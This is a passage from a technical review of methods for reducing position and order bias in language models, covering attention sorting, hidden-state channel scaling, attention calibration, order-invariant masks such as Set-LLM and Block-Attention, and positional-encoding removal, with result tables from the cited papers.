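Sorting the documents by a fixed rule before giving them to an unchanged model is a much simpler way to make the output independent of their order, because every order then produces the same prompt. Beyond this, PINE and RoToR add attention in both directions between documents. Yoon and colleagues compare RoToR with an unchanged model that reads the documents in their given order. A better test of the new attention would give the unchanged model documents sorted by the same rule, especially where MonoT5 supplies the ranking.

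Attention Sorting, an earlier method, generates one token, moves the documents that received the most attention to the end of the prompt, and repeats this before answering. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2023), in *Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias In Long Context Language Models*, found that models give a relevant document more attention than an irrelevant one at the same position, even when they fail to use the relevant one in their answer. Their method is not order-invariant, because the first attention measurements depend on the original order. PINE avoids this by computing importance without positional encoding.

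*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether correcting the measured attention for position could replace the repeated sorting. An automated research system designed and ran the study, using prompts of about 28,000 tokens with roughly 166 documents. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K |
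|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8 | 35.8 |
| One sort | 94.8 | 47.2 |
| One sort, corrected for position | 94.8 | 55.8 |
| Five sorts | 95.5 | 70.7 |

The first model placed the relevant document near the end after a single sort, so the correction had nothing to improve. The second model has a severe recency bias, and the correction closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five. That figure may be too high, because the researchers chose the correction's settings using the test questions.

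These gains are much larger than PINE's because Attention Sorting exploits position bias by moving the relevant document to where the model is most accurate. This can raise average accuracy well above that of a random order. PINE also places important documents nearest to the question, but it ranks them using attention computed in a way the model never used in training. This may be why its advantage shrinks when there are many documents.

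### Labels and inputs whose order matters

To use PINE or RoToR, someone has to mark which parts of the prompt are interchangeable. Yoon and colleagues note that current methods require a single block of segments with ordinary text before and after it, so they cannot handle several blocks separated by other text.

As with Set-Based Prompting, labels that reveal the documents' order can bring back its effect. With 30 documents, the accuracy of RoToR's text rule ranged from 56.2% to 64.6% depending on the answer's position when the documents were numbered, and from 59.0% to 59.5% when they were not. The text rule is especially vulnerable because sorting documents that begin with a number largely restores their original order. The same problem affects a judge whose prompt names the responses A and B. PINE gives the same verdict if the responses swap places and keep their labels, but it does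 not remove a preference for the letter A.

In other cases, the order carries meaning. An option such as "none of the above" makes sense only after the others. The mathematics test started with 220 problems chosen for their interchangeable conditions, but even of these, Wang and colleagues kept only 95. They removed the problems that no longer read smoothly when reordered, for example because a pronoun came before the name it referred to.

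On MMLU, the unchanged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 65.5% over different orders of the options, while the invariant methods PINE and RoToR averaged 63.6% and 62.8%. To recover the lost accuracy, Yoon and colleagues run both the unchanged model and RoToR, and keep the unchanged model's answer if its confidence plus 0.2 is higher than RoToR's. This raised the average to 65.7%, only 0.2 points above the unchanged model. Always choosing correctly between the two answers would have given 72.7%, so confidence is a poor guide to which answer to trust. The combination also still depends on the order of the options, and its accuracy was 2.8 points lower over the other orders than in the original one, the same drop as for the unchanged model.

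When a task needs some information about order, a partial change may work better. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, studied models that answer questions about several images. Fully bidirectional attention between images made accuracy more even across positions but also lowered it. Their method, SoFA, instead mixes the two masks in every second layer:

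$$M = (1-\sigma)\,M_{\text{causal}} + \sigma\,M_{\text{bidirectional}} .$$

SoFA lets an image attend to a later one with a fraction $\sigma$ of the usual weight. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, the answers of the 8-billion-parameter model Idefics2 differed between its best and worst image orders for 41.6% of the questions, and SoFA reduced this to 12.4%. Across image orders, the model's lowest accuracy rose by 3.9 points, its average by 1.7 and its highest by 0.4. The best $\sigma$, averaged over the tested models, was 0.75 for comparing pairs of images but 0.25 for video, where frame order matters.

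## Can the bias be corrected in hidden states or attention weights instead?

Some methods leave the positional encoding and attention mask unchanged and correct their effects later, by rescaling part of the hidden states or adjusting attention weights after the model computes them. These corrections are small and need no training, but they require an estimate of how much of a signal comes from position, and none of them makes the output independent of input order.

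### How the mask writes position into hidden states

In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether positional information in hidden states contributes to the bias. They gave Mistral-7B a list of 50 key-value pairs and measured the attention from the prompt's last token. In layers 15 to 20, that token attended to the requested pair wherever it was placed in the list, but less strongly when the pair was in the middle.

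They then changed the causal mask in layers 2 to 8 only, so that the tokens of the wanted pair could attend only to one another and to the first token of the prompt. The mask and the encoding in layers 15 to 20 stayed the same, so any change there had to come through the hidden states. Retrieval accuracy and attention to the wanted pair rose at every position, and attention to a pair in the middle came close to the level for a pair at the beginning. Giving the wanted pair the RoPE positions of the last pair helped less, and giving it those of the first pair lowered accuracy when the wanted pair was near the end.

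The cropped mask may do more than change a positional signal, because it also keeps the other pairs' content out of the wanted pair's vectors. It could also turn the wanted pair into an attention sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) forced the sixteenth token of a text to concentrate its attention on itself, as the first token always must. A score for how often that position acts as a sink rose from 0.01 to 0.84 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 0.04 to 0.15 in a later version of Mistral-7B.

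Yu and colleagues next looked for channels (single entries of the hidden-state vector) whose average value rises or falls steadily with a token's position. Mistral-7B has one at entry 213. Subtracting 0.3 from this entry for the tokens of one pair raised attention to that pair above the level of the first pair, whether or not the altered pair was the wanted one.

The signal in this channel comes mainly from the attention mask. Subtracting 200 from the RoPE positions of tokens 400 to 600 barely changed the signal, but preventing those tokens from attending to the first 400 changed it sharply. Adjusting only the positional encoding therefore leaves this signal in place.

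*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) distinguishes between the absolute position information that an attention head gets directly from the mask and the information that reaches it through the hidden states of earlier layers. Rescaling a hidden-state channel can correct only the second.

### Finding and scaling one channel

Yu and colleagues find the channel as follows:

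1. Run the model on 2,000 random strings of 1,000 tokens and average the hidden states at each position.
2. Discard the first 30 positions, where values are often extreme, and fit a cubic curve to each channel. Keep the channels whose curve only rises or only falls in more than a quarter of the layers.
3. Of these, keep the ten smoothest, meaning those with the smallest $\int |h''(p)|^2\,dp$, where $h(p)$ is the channel's value at position $p$.
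4. Scale each of the ten in turn on 100 key-value examples, and choose the channel with the lowest loss. Choose the multiplier in the same way from 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1.

The search takes about ten minutes. Testing every channel of a 7-billion-parameter model would take nearly three days.

The method then multiplies the channel by the chosen number $\beta$, but only when computing the last token's query and the keys it is compared with. The values and all other tokens' attention stay the same. The change applies only to middle layers, such as layers 10 to 25 of 32, because scaling the channel everywhere made the models unstable.

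The effect on attention follows from the formula for a key. Let $c_j$ be the channel's value at token $j$, and let $\mathbf{u}$ be the column of the key matrix that multiplies it. Leaving aside normalisation and RoPE, scaling changes the key to

$$\bar{\mathbf{k}}_j = \mathbf{k}_j + (\beta-1)\,c_j\,\mathbf{u},$$

which shifts the score of token $j$ by $(\beta-1)\,c_j\,(\bar{\mathbf{q}}\cdot\mathbf{u})/\sqrt d$, where $\bar{\mathbf{q}}$ is the last token's new query. Since $c_j$ changes steadily with position, the shift tilts attention towards one end of the prompt.

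If the channel adds 1, 0.5 and 0 to the scores of three equally relevant tokens, the softmax gives them 51%, 31% and 19% of the attention. Multiplying the channel by 0 gives each token a third, and multiplying it by −1 reverses the original shares. Yu and colleagues saw this pattern in Vicuna-7B, where multipliers above 1 favoured the beginning of the list and strongly negative multipliers favoured the end.

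They tested eight models on 20 documents and on 140 key-value pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after scaling, with means and gaps calculated from five positions.

| Model | Documents, mean | Documents, gap | Pairs, mean | Pairs, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 31.3 → 40.6 | 14.4 → 18.2 | 55.6 → 63.8 | 53.4 → 56.6 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 44.1 → 49.3 | 11.4 → 14.8 | 71.0 → 53.9 | 47.8 → 67.8 |
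| Vicuna-7B-16K | 53.1 → 56.4 | 24.6 → 12.6 | 20.0 → 31.1 | 98.2 → 90.2 |
| Vicuna-13B-16K | 50.2 → 52.6 | 23.0 → 19.8 | 62.2 → 73.1 | 77.4 → 61.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 59.5 → 60.9 | 7.6 → 7.6 | 94.2 → 94.2 | 10.8 → 7.0 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 28.0 → 34.6 | 4.4 → 4.6 | 82.3 → 97.5 | 37.6 → 3.8 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 56.8 → 58.3 | 21.2 → 13.8 | 79.6 → 92.5 | 43.6 → 22.2 |
| MPT-30B-Chat | 47.4 → 50.0 | 42.2 → 34.4 | 50.7 → 65.9 | 42.4 → 52.4 |

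In question answering, mean accuracy rose for every model, but the gap between positions narrowed only for the four that had strongly favoured the first document. The Llama 2 models already did best when the answer was in the last document, and scaling the channel strengthened that bias. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose by 13.6 points for the last document but by only 1.2 for the first. For both Llama models, the search had set the multiplier to −1, which reverses the channel's signal instead of removing it. The search minimises average loss, so it doesn't require accuracy to become more even across positions.

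Most of the largest gain in question answering, 9.3 points for Llama-2-7B, therefore comes from something other than reduced position bias. The MPT-30B results are also informative because that model uses ALiBi's distance penalties instead of RoPE, so methods that rescale rotary positions do not apply to it.

A steady trend with position is a weak guide to which channel to scale, and the search selects mostly by the loss measured on labelled examples. In question answering, four of five models scored the same without the requirement that the channel rise or fall steadily, and the fifth lost 0.9 points. Without the test on labelled examples, Llama-2-7B and Gemma scored below their unmodified versions. Scaling two channels was worse than scaling one in all five models.

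With the correction, MMLU accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.6 points in the three models tested, and their ability to put events in chronological order did not fall. Llama-2-7B's running time on one GPU increased from 14 to 15 minutes for the document test and from 22 to 32 minutes for the longer key-value test.

In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) shift the hidden states in many channels at once. They study prompts whose sources contradict one another. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct summarised documents about different people or things with the same name, the first document accounted for 69% of the measured contribution to the summary. Their method needs no labelled examples, but it has to run the model on each source separately. It then averages the resulting activations and moves the activations for the full prompt in that direction.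 The average does not depend on the order of the sources, but the activations it corrects still do. They report higher accuracy and more balanced summaries.

### Subtracting the positional part of attention

Attention calibration works on the weights themselves. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in a paper that is also called *Found in the Middle*, like the one on Ms-PoE. They model the average attention that the tokens of document $x$ receive in place $k$ as

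$$\mathrm{Attn}(x,k) = \mathrm{rel}(x) + \mathrm{bias}(k) + \epsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{rel}(x)$ is the document's relevance, $\mathrm{bias}(k)$ depends only on the place, and $\epsilon$ is noise. To estimate the bias, they put the same uninformative dummy document in each place and record its attention. Subtracting this from the attention to a real document in that place leaves the document's relevance, up to a constant.

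In an invented example, documents A, B and C are equally long, and the attention values are in ten-thousandths.

| | A, 1st place | B, 2nd place | C, 3rd place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the document | 5.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Attention to the dummy there | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Calibrated attention | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| New share of the documents' attention | 0.6% | 94.7% | 4.7% |

B receives the least attention but is the most relevant. The last row shows the softmax of the calibrated values after dividing them by 0.00005, the temperature Hsieh and colleagues use. The method scales all the token weights in a document by the same factor to give the document its new share, and keeps the total attention to the documents unchanged. At this temperature, small differences in estimated relevance become very large differences in attention, so an error in the estimate can shift much of the attention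 to the wrong document.

The correction assumes that a document's relevance and its position have additive effects on the attention it gets. Hsieh and colleagues tested this with Vicuna-7B-16K on 100 questions with 20 documents. If one document got more attention in position $k$ than in position $l$, another document did too in 83% of cases. If one document got more attention than another in the same position, it also got more in a different position in 72% of cases. Guessing would give 50%. The difference in attention between two documents in one position had a rank correlation of 0.76 with their difference in another.

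The additive model fails if a favourable position multiplies a document's attention. There is reason to expect this, because adding to a token's score in the softmax multiplies its weight before normalisation. A document twice as relevant as the dummy would then get 10 in first place, and one three times as relevant would get 3 in second. Subtracting the dummy's values of 5 and 1 leaves 5 and 2, which ranks the wrong document first. Dividing by them gives 2 and 3, which is the correct order. Hsieh and colleagues also fitted a model in which relevance and position multiply, and its correlation was almost the same as the additive model's, at 0.75.

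The additive model also fails if a document's relevance depends on other documents, for example when one document supplies the name needed to recognise another as relevant. And because attention weights sum to one, a very relevant document reduces the attention on all the others, including the dummy document.

Despite these weaknesses, calibration recovers useful information. When the document containing the answer was in the middle of 20 documents, it was among the three with the most raw attention 21% of the time, barely above the 15% expected by chance. After calibration, it was among the top three 68% of the time.

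Hsieh and colleagues then applied the correction in the last 16 layers of two 7-billion-parameter models. They tested the models on the questions from Liu and colleagues' test and on SynthWiki, a set of questions about fictional people that models cannot answer from memory. The table gives percent accuracy with 20 documents.

| Test, model | Version | 1st | 10th | 20th | Mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
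| MDQA, Vicuna | Unchanged | 71.9 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 56.6 | 24.6 |
| | Calibrated | 66.4 | 56.2 | 51.8 | 58.1 | 14.7 |
| MDQA, Tulu 2 | Unchanged | 56.9 | 35.3 | 46.6 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| | Calibrated | 57.2 | 43.1 | 61.5 | 53.9 | 18.4 |
| SynthWiki, Vicuna | Unchanged | 53.7 | 43.6 | 60.2 | 52.5 | 16.6 |
| | Calibrated | 57.8 | 51.2 | 68.8 | 59.3 | 17.6 |
| SynthWiki, Tulu 2 | Unchanged | 80.4 | 60.3 | 95.8 | 78.8 | 35.5 |
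| | Calibrated | 82.2 | 75.2 | 96.1 | 84.5 | 21.0 |

Accuracy in the middle rose by 8 to 15 points. The means understate the benefit when the answer could be anywhere, because two of the three measured positions are at the ends. If accuracy changes linearly between these positions, Vicuna's average in the first test rises by 3.1 points over all 20 positions, compared with 1.5 over the three measured.

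The procedure takes a lot of compute because the number of extra forward passes grows with the number of documents. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) describes it as one run for each position of the dummy document, which means about 20 extra runs for 20 documents.

Later work suggests that removing the positional part completely may be too much. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) applied the idea to embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search. Stronger correction improved retrieval of information late in a text but worsened it for information at the beginning. A half-strength correction in half the layers gave the best compromise.

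### Scaling attention to the first token

Qiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Role of Initial Saliency in U-Shaped Attention Bias*, trace part of the preference for the start of the prompt to the first token. They found that tokens that attend strongly to the first token go on to receive more attention from the last token. Early tokens have few others to attend to, so they tend to give the first token a larger share. If a token must give each of $n$ other tokens a weight of at least $\varepsilon$, at most $1-n\varepsilon$ remains for the first token, and this limit falls as $n$ grows.

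Qiang and colleagues tested this by intervening on 200 questions with ten documents. Weakening the link between the first token and the first two documents reduced the number of highly attended tokens in those documents. Strengthening the link for the fifth and sixth documents increased the number in those documents.

Their method finds the documents in each layer that hold more than a set share of the highly attended tokens. In middle layers only, it weakens these documents' attention to the first token and strengthens the other documents' attention to it. With 20 documents, mean accuracy rose from 34.3% to 37.9% for Llama-2-7B, but by less than one point for Vicuna-7B, Tulu-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. The gap narrowed by 3 points for Vicuna and by about one point at most for the other models. Adding the method to Yu and colleagues' channel scaling raised each model's mean accuracy by a further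 0.4 to 1.1 points, so the two corrections overlap little or are both weak.

Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroTuning*, make a simpler change. They multiply the weight $a_0$ that the last token gives the first token by $\gamma$ and renormalise:

$$a'_0 = \frac{\gamma a_0}{1+(\gamma-1)a_0}, \qquad a'_i = \frac{a_i}{1+(\gamma-1)a_0} \quad (i \ge 1).$$

All other weights change by the same factor. If the first token has a weight of 0.6 and three documents have 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, halving the first token's weight before renormalising raises the documents to 0.29, 0.14 and 0.14, so the first document still gets twice as much as each of the others. Within one head, the method can't move attention from one document to another. It can affect position bias only indirectly, by changing the balance between heads or what later layers receive. The method raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on seven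 multiple-choice tests from 58.8% to 61.5%, but Han and colleagues did not measure accuracy by position.

### Correcting attention to sort documents in one pass

Corrected attention scores can also be used to reorder the prompt. Attention Sorting repeatedly moves the documents that receive the most attention to the end. Tang and colleagues reasoned that it needs several rounds only because position distorts the first measurement.

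Their correction needs no dummy document. It assumes that nearly all of the roughly 166 documents in a prompt are irrelevant, so that their attention reveals the positional curve:

1. Add up the attention from the first generated token to each document, over all layers and heads.
2. Set aside the documents with the most attention, which may be relevant.
3. Divide the places into 20 or 40 groups, take the median or mean attention in each, and join these values into a curve.
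4. Subtract the curve from each document's attention, or divide by it, and use the result to reorder the documents.

The correction made no difference for Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct, because one ordinary sort already placed the correct document at position 164.9 on average. For YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K, it closed only slightly more than a third of the gap between sorting once and sorting five times.

Tang and colleagues conclude that repeated sorting does something besides removing bias, but they did not measure what. One plausible reason is that the model rereads the documents in a new order after each sort. A relevant document that moves closer to the end may then stand out more clearly, whereas a correction can only rescale the first measurement, including its noise. The estimate of the curve may also be inaccurate. For the YaRN model, they set aside the top 0.5% of documents, which is less than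 one document out of 166. If rounding left the right document in, its own attention raised the baseline for its group of about four. Reporting where the corrected sort placed the right document in the YaRN prompts would help separate these explanations.

### Comparison with changes to the encoding and the mask

| Method | What it alters | What it must estimate or choose | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
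| Ms-PoE, LPES | Rotary positions, by head or by layer | A range of factors, or one factor per layer | None |
| PINE | The mask and the documents' positions, in every layer | Nothing beforehand; it ranks documents while running | Same output for every order, apart from ties and rounding |
| Channel scaling | The last token's attention scores, in middle layers | A channel, a multiplier and a range of layers for each model | None |
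| Attention calibration | Attention to documents, in the later layers | The dummy's attention in every place, and a temperature | Total attention to the documents stays the same |
| Qiang and colleagues' method | Document tokens' attention to the first token, in middle layers | Multipliers, a threshold and a range of layers | None |

These corrections would lack PINE's guarantee even with a perfect estimate of the positional term. If calibration made the last token's attention to each document the same for every order, the causal mask would still make each document's vectors depend on which documents came before it. The last token would therefore receive different content with the same attention weights.

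## Does training the model on the new mask recover lost accuracy?

A trained model's accuracy often falls when its mask and positions are changed to ones it wasn't trained on. With Set-Based Prompting, for example, Llama 3 scored about as low on MMLU as it did with its worst ordering of the answer options. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, can adapt the model to the change. It usually recovers most or all of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions and retrieved passages.

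A fair test compares the model fine-tuned with the new mask to an ordinary model given the same fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on a task improves accuracy under any mask. Egressy and Stühmer's fine-tuning of an unaltered Gemma 2B on CommonsenseQA raised its accuracy from 34.9% to 78.3%. But fine-tuning does not remove the model's dependence on the order of the answer options. On ARC-Challenge, a four-option school science test, an ordinary fine-tuned Gemma 2B averaged 55.2% accuracy over all orders but answered only 23.7% of the questions correctly in every order.

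### The four steps of Set-LLM

Egressy and Stühmer turn an ordinary model into an order-invariant one, Set-LLM, by making four changes before they fine-tune it:

1. Remove the sequential positions, so that RoPE gives every token the same rotation.
2. Replace the causal mask with a prefix mask that covers the whole prompt, so that all prompt tokens attend to one another.
3. Number the tokens again, but start every option in a set at the same position. The text after the set continues as if the options had stood in a row. In the earlier seven-token example, the question would take position 7 instead of 5.
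4. Block attention between options in the same set.

After the first two steps, the model cannot detect word order at all. The third step restores this ability within each option. The fourth keeps the words of different options apart, which shared positions alone cannot do, as the earlier example about Paris and London showed.

Set-LLM separates the options less strictly than Set-Based Prompting does. The options and the text around them attend to each other, so information from one option can reach another through that text in two layers. In principle, this could help with questions where the model needs a name from one document to recognise another. But it also prevents a system from storing a document's keys and values and reusing them for other questions.

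Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned Gemma 2B separately at each stage and on each of four tests. PIQA has two options per question, SIQA (a test about social situations) has three, ARC-Challenge has four and CommonsenseQA has five. The table gives accuracy in percent. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the average over orders and the second is the accuracy in adversarial order, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every tested order. A single figure means the two are equal.

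| Version of Gemma 2B | PIQA | ARC | CommonsenseQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.1 / 76.8 | 55.2 / 23.7 | 78.3 / 69.6 | 74.8 / 63.0 |
| Step 1 | 74.4 / 63.6 | 35.7 / 14.8 | 68.5 / 57.3 | 63.2 / 48.6 |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 74.5 | 32.1 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Steps 1 to 3 | 81.2 | 51.3 | 77.3 | 71.2 |
| Steps 1 to 4 | 84.3 | 57.8 | 79.9 | 75.4 |

Removing the positions alone leaves the model order-dependent, because the causal mask still encodes order. The last step adds 2.6 to 6.5 points, a smaller effect than the Paris and London example might suggest. The model seems to choose by scoring the full text of each option as an answer, and the normal word order of that text probably limits the damage from mixing.

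### Results on five base models

For the main comparison, Egressy and Stühmer first trained each model on about 10,000 general instruction-following examples, with either the ordinary or the new mask, and then on each test's training questions. In Gemma 2B, the instruction-following stage raised Set-LLM's accuracy on ARC by 7.3 points, but the ordinary model's by only 1.1. ARC has 1,119 training questions, which may be too few for a model to adapt to a new mask.

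| Model | Version | PIQA | ARC | CommonsenseQA | SIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Ordinary | 84.0 / 77.3 | 56.3 / 26.9 | 77.9 / 68.5 | 74.3 / 64.0 |
| | Set-LLM | 85.8 | 65.0 | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Gemma 7B | Ordinary | 92.8 / 89.5 | 83.5 / 64.3 | 85.5 / 79.1 | 80.9 / 74.1 |
| | Set-LLM | 93.0 | 83.5 | 84.9 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Ordinary | 79.6 / 71.3 | 53.6 / 21.9 | 74.5 / 64.2 | 71.8 / 62.8 |
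| | Set-LLM | 81.7 | 59.3 | 76.7 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary | 86.9 / 81.7 | 74.2 / 53.1 | 81.3 / 74.9 | 77.5 / 70.4 |
| | Set-LLM | 88.4 | 75.9 | 83.3 | 80.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 90.8 / 86.3 | 83.0 / 64.5 | 84.0 / 77.9 | 80.8 / 73.9 |
| | Set-LLM | 91.6 | 84.1 | 85.3 | 81.5 |

Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's average over orders in 18 of the 20 comparisons, so invariance did not reduce accuracy here. The gain averaged 3.7 points for Gemma 2B and 2.6 for the smallest Llama model, but only 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and zero for Gemma 7B. Each result comes from a single training run, and a difference of one point on ARC's 1,172 test questions is within sampling error. For the larger models, it is safest to conclude that Set-LLM matches the ordinary model.

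A user could also run the ordinary model on every order of the answer choices and take a majority vote. Set-LLM was more accurate than this in 16 of the 20 comparisons, although the vote was more accurate on ARC for the three largest models. With Gemma 2B, the vote took 8,621 seconds on ARC, compared with 365 for Set-LLM and 358 for one run of the ordinary model.

Training takes little compute. Egressy and Stühmer trained each model for one to four hours per test on a single H200 GPU, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

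### Rounding and exact invariance

Egressy and Stühmer trained the models in 16-bit bfloat16 but tested them in 32-bit precision to avoid rounding errors, which can bring back a slight order dependence. For example, bfloat16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and adding that to 256 gives 258.

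Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, measured how often this changes an answer. They applied shared positions and blocked attention, without further training, to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They then tested it on 75 questions, each with its four options in all 24 orders.

| Version | Same answer in all 24 orders (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
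|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 16-bit | 49.3 | 38.9 |
| Unchanged, 32-bit | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| New mask and positions, 16-bit | 93.3 | 39.6 |
| New mask and positions, 32-bit | 100 | 38.7 |
| New mask and positions, 16-bit, fixed order of computation | 100 | 38.7 |

Rounding affected the answers to 5 of the 75 questions and had little effect on average accuracy. It matters mainly to users who need a strict guarantee that the order of the options never changes the answer. Higher precision can provide that guarantee, and so can computing attention over the options in a fixed order derived from their text, as the software does in the last row. Sorting the options by a text-based rule before running the model should work equally well, and with this mask the choice of rule would make almost no difference to accuracy.

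### Training objectives and matched comparisons

Brown and McIlroy fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models on 12,147 MMLU questions in the format of Set-Based Prompting. The training objective turned out to be decisive. Cross-entropy, the usual objective, raises the probability of the correct option's text, and it made accuracy worse. A contrastive objective, which also pushes down the wrong options, improved it:

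$$L = \max\big(0,\; m - (p - \max_i n_i)\big).$$

Here $p$ is the average log-probability per token of the correct option, the $n_i$ are the same quantity for the wrong options, and the margin $m$ is 1. If the correct option scores −1.2 and the best wrong option scores −1.5, the model already chooses correctly, but the loss is still 0.7, so training continues to widen the difference.

Brown and McIlroy plot the accuracies without giving exact figures, but the plots clearly show a gain. On CommonsenseQA, which they did not use for training, both models were more accurate with the new format after contrastive training than with ordinary prompts before it, even when a question counted as correct if the model got it right in either of two orders. Some of this gain may come from practice at multiple-choice questions, because the models given ordinary prompts had not been fine-tuned.

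Cross-entropy alone cannot be the obstacle, since Egressy and Stühmer used it successfully. The two papers also differ in their models, masks and training settings, and neither isolates the cause.

Cheng and colleagues train the model without using correct answers. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, receives each question in its original order and assigns a probability to each option. The model with the new mask, the student, learns to match these probabilities, and training changes only small additions to its attention matrices. The teacher has its own position bias, but the student cannot reproduce a preference for the first option because the new format does not reveal which option came first. Across three models, accuracy over all orders was 2.0 to 4.2 points higher with this training than with supervised fine-tuning.

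Amit (2026) made a more closely matched comparison in *Permutation-Robust Decision Modeling with Candidate-Independent Block-Causal Attention*. Amit trained three models to choose among candidate actions, once with the causal mask and once with separated candidates and reset positions, using the same data and training schedule.

| Model | Accuracy, causal (%) | Accuracy, separated (%) | Choices that changed with order, causal (%) | Choices that changed with order, separated (%) |
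|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.4 | 84.7 | 8.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.8 | 85.0 | 18.2 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 91.1 | 92.2 | 7.2 | 0.7 |

The remaining changes probably come from rounding, because the models ran in bfloat16. In Gemma 3 1B, separating the candidates without resetting their positions left 3.8% of choices dependent on order. Resetting the positions without separating the candidates increased that share to 12.2% and lowered accuracy to 79.6%, so training cannot make up for a missing mask. On data unlike the training set, separation raised or lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

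### Fine-tuning for separately processed passages

The best evidence on documents comes from work on making models respond faster. In *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling*, Ma, Wang and Lan (2024) process each retrieved passage separately so that a system can store its keys and values. Before reusing a passage, they rotate its keys to match its place in the new prompt. Reusing 32,000 tokens of stored passages cuts the wait for the first word of the answer from 3.6 seconds to 45 milliseconds.

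The table compares two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, one fine-tuned with the new mask and the other with ordinary fine-tuning. Both were trained on general instructions and 20,000 questions with ten passages each. Accuracies are in percent.

| Version | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, tuned | 73.2 | 74.8 | 61.5 | 75.8 | 71.3 |
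| Switched to separate passages without further training | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.3 | 66.5 | 50.0 |
| Tuned on separate passages | 72.2 | 72.3 | 60.4 | 75.1 | 70.0 |

Switching the mask without training lowered accuracy by 21 points, and training recovered about 20 of them. Ma and colleagues report a remaining difference of at most 1%, but on HotpotQA it is 2.5 points. Both HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA require facts from more than one document, but only 2WikiMultiHopQA was in the training data. The model may therefore have learned to combine passages partly in ways specific to the questions it was trained on.

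These results do not show whether position bias fell. In the model of Ma and colleagues, the passages keep different positions, so the output can still depend on their order, and the passages were always sorted by retrieval score. If the training prompts were sorted the same way, the model could have learned to favour the end of the list, where the best passages usually stood. Brown and McIlroy did not measure accuracy by document position either, as they reordered only answer options. In their format, accuracy could not vary with document position, but its level would still be informative. For the model of Ma and colleagues, both the level of accuracy across positions and how it varies are unknown.

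### Removing the positional encoding after pretraining

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger change. Its method, DroPE, trains a model with RoPE, removes RoPE from every layer, and then continues training at the original input length. The causal mask stays and becomes the model's only source of information about word order.

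RoPE helps early in training because a new network without it learns positional patterns slowly. If every token in a text is the same and there is no positional encoding, all keys are identical and every head spreads its attention evenly. Small changes to the query or key matrices then make no difference, so training can't improve them. Gelberg and colleagues prove that an untrained network is close to this state on ordinary text, because its token vectors are nearly alike. RoPE avoids the problem by rotating identical keys by different angles.

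A model with about 500 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens, reached a perplexity of 21.73 when RoPE was removed for the last 2 billion tokens, almost the same as the 21.72 with RoPE throughout. Training without any positional encoding from the start gave 23.77. When the method was applied to SmolLM-360M, an already trained model, it regained over 95% of its original performance on standard short tests within 5 billion tokens. With a longer schedule, it averaged 53.4%, compared with 53.1% before.

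This much training appears necessary. The first step of Set-LLM also removes positions under a causal mask, and Gemma 2B with this change still scored 10 to 20 points below the ordinary version after fine-tuning on a single test.

To test DroPE on longer contexts, Gelberg and colleagues hid a number in texts longer than those used in training. The unchanged SmolLM never found it. At twice the training length, SmolLM found it 74.9% of the time with DroPE and 48.3% with YaRN. At eight times the length, the figures were 52.2% and 12.2%. Each figure is an average over all depths in the text, so it does not show whether numbers in the middle were harder to find. This is worth checking because, in theory, removing RoPE removes a preference for recent tokens but leaves the causal mask's preference for early ones. Reporting the existing runs by depth could settle the question.

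DroPE might also make order invariance easier to achieve. Without positional encoding, documents that attend to one another need no position numbers, so PINE's ranking would be unnecessary. A causal mask within each document would still supply word order. Gelberg and colleagues did not test this combination.

### Narrow tests and losses elsewhere

Most of these fine-tuned models had to choose among short options, and their training transfers only partly to similar tests. After training on ARC, Set-LLM with Gemma 2B scored 63.4% on CommonsenseQA, compared with 57.6% for the ordinary model trained on ARC. Set-LLM scored 80.2% when trained on CommonsenseQA.

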